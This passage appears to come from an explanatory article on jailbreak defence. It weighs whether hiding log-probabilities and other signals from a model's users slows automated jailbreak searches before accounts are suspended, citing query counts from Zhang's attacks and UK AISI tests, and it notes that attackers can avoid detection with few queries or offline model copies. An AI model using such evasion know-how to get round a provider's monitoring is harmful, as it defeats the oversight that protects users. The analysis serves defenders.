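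Whether the extra time helps the provider depends on how long the search was originally. Suppose again that each account lasts for about 100 queries before the provider suspends it, and that hiding a signal makes every search ten times longer. A search that grows from 5 queries to 50 still finishes on its first account. One that grows from 50 to 500 needs about five accounts instead of one, and one that grows from 5,000 to 50,000 needs about 500 instead of 50.

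Zhang's text-only jailbreaks averaged fewer than 80 queries on every target, so most would probably have finished before the first suspension. Hiding log-probabilities gave those targets little protection. UK AISI's searches took hundreds of thousands of queries, which gives a provider plenty of time to react if it is watching. Hiding a signal is therefore most useful on safeguards that are already hard to break, and the critics are largely right that it does little for weak ones.

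The delay doesn't help even a strong safeguard if attackers search elsewhere. MITRE's *Verify Attack* points out that attackers can test an attack with very few queries or on an offline copy of the model, which makes the test hard to detect.

A provider can avoid overestimating its safeguard by giving its own testers every signal that it hides from the public, much as OpenAI did for UK AISI with GPT-5.6. If those testers need only a few dozen queries to find a jailbreak, the provider should fix the safeguard before spending much effort on hiding the scores.
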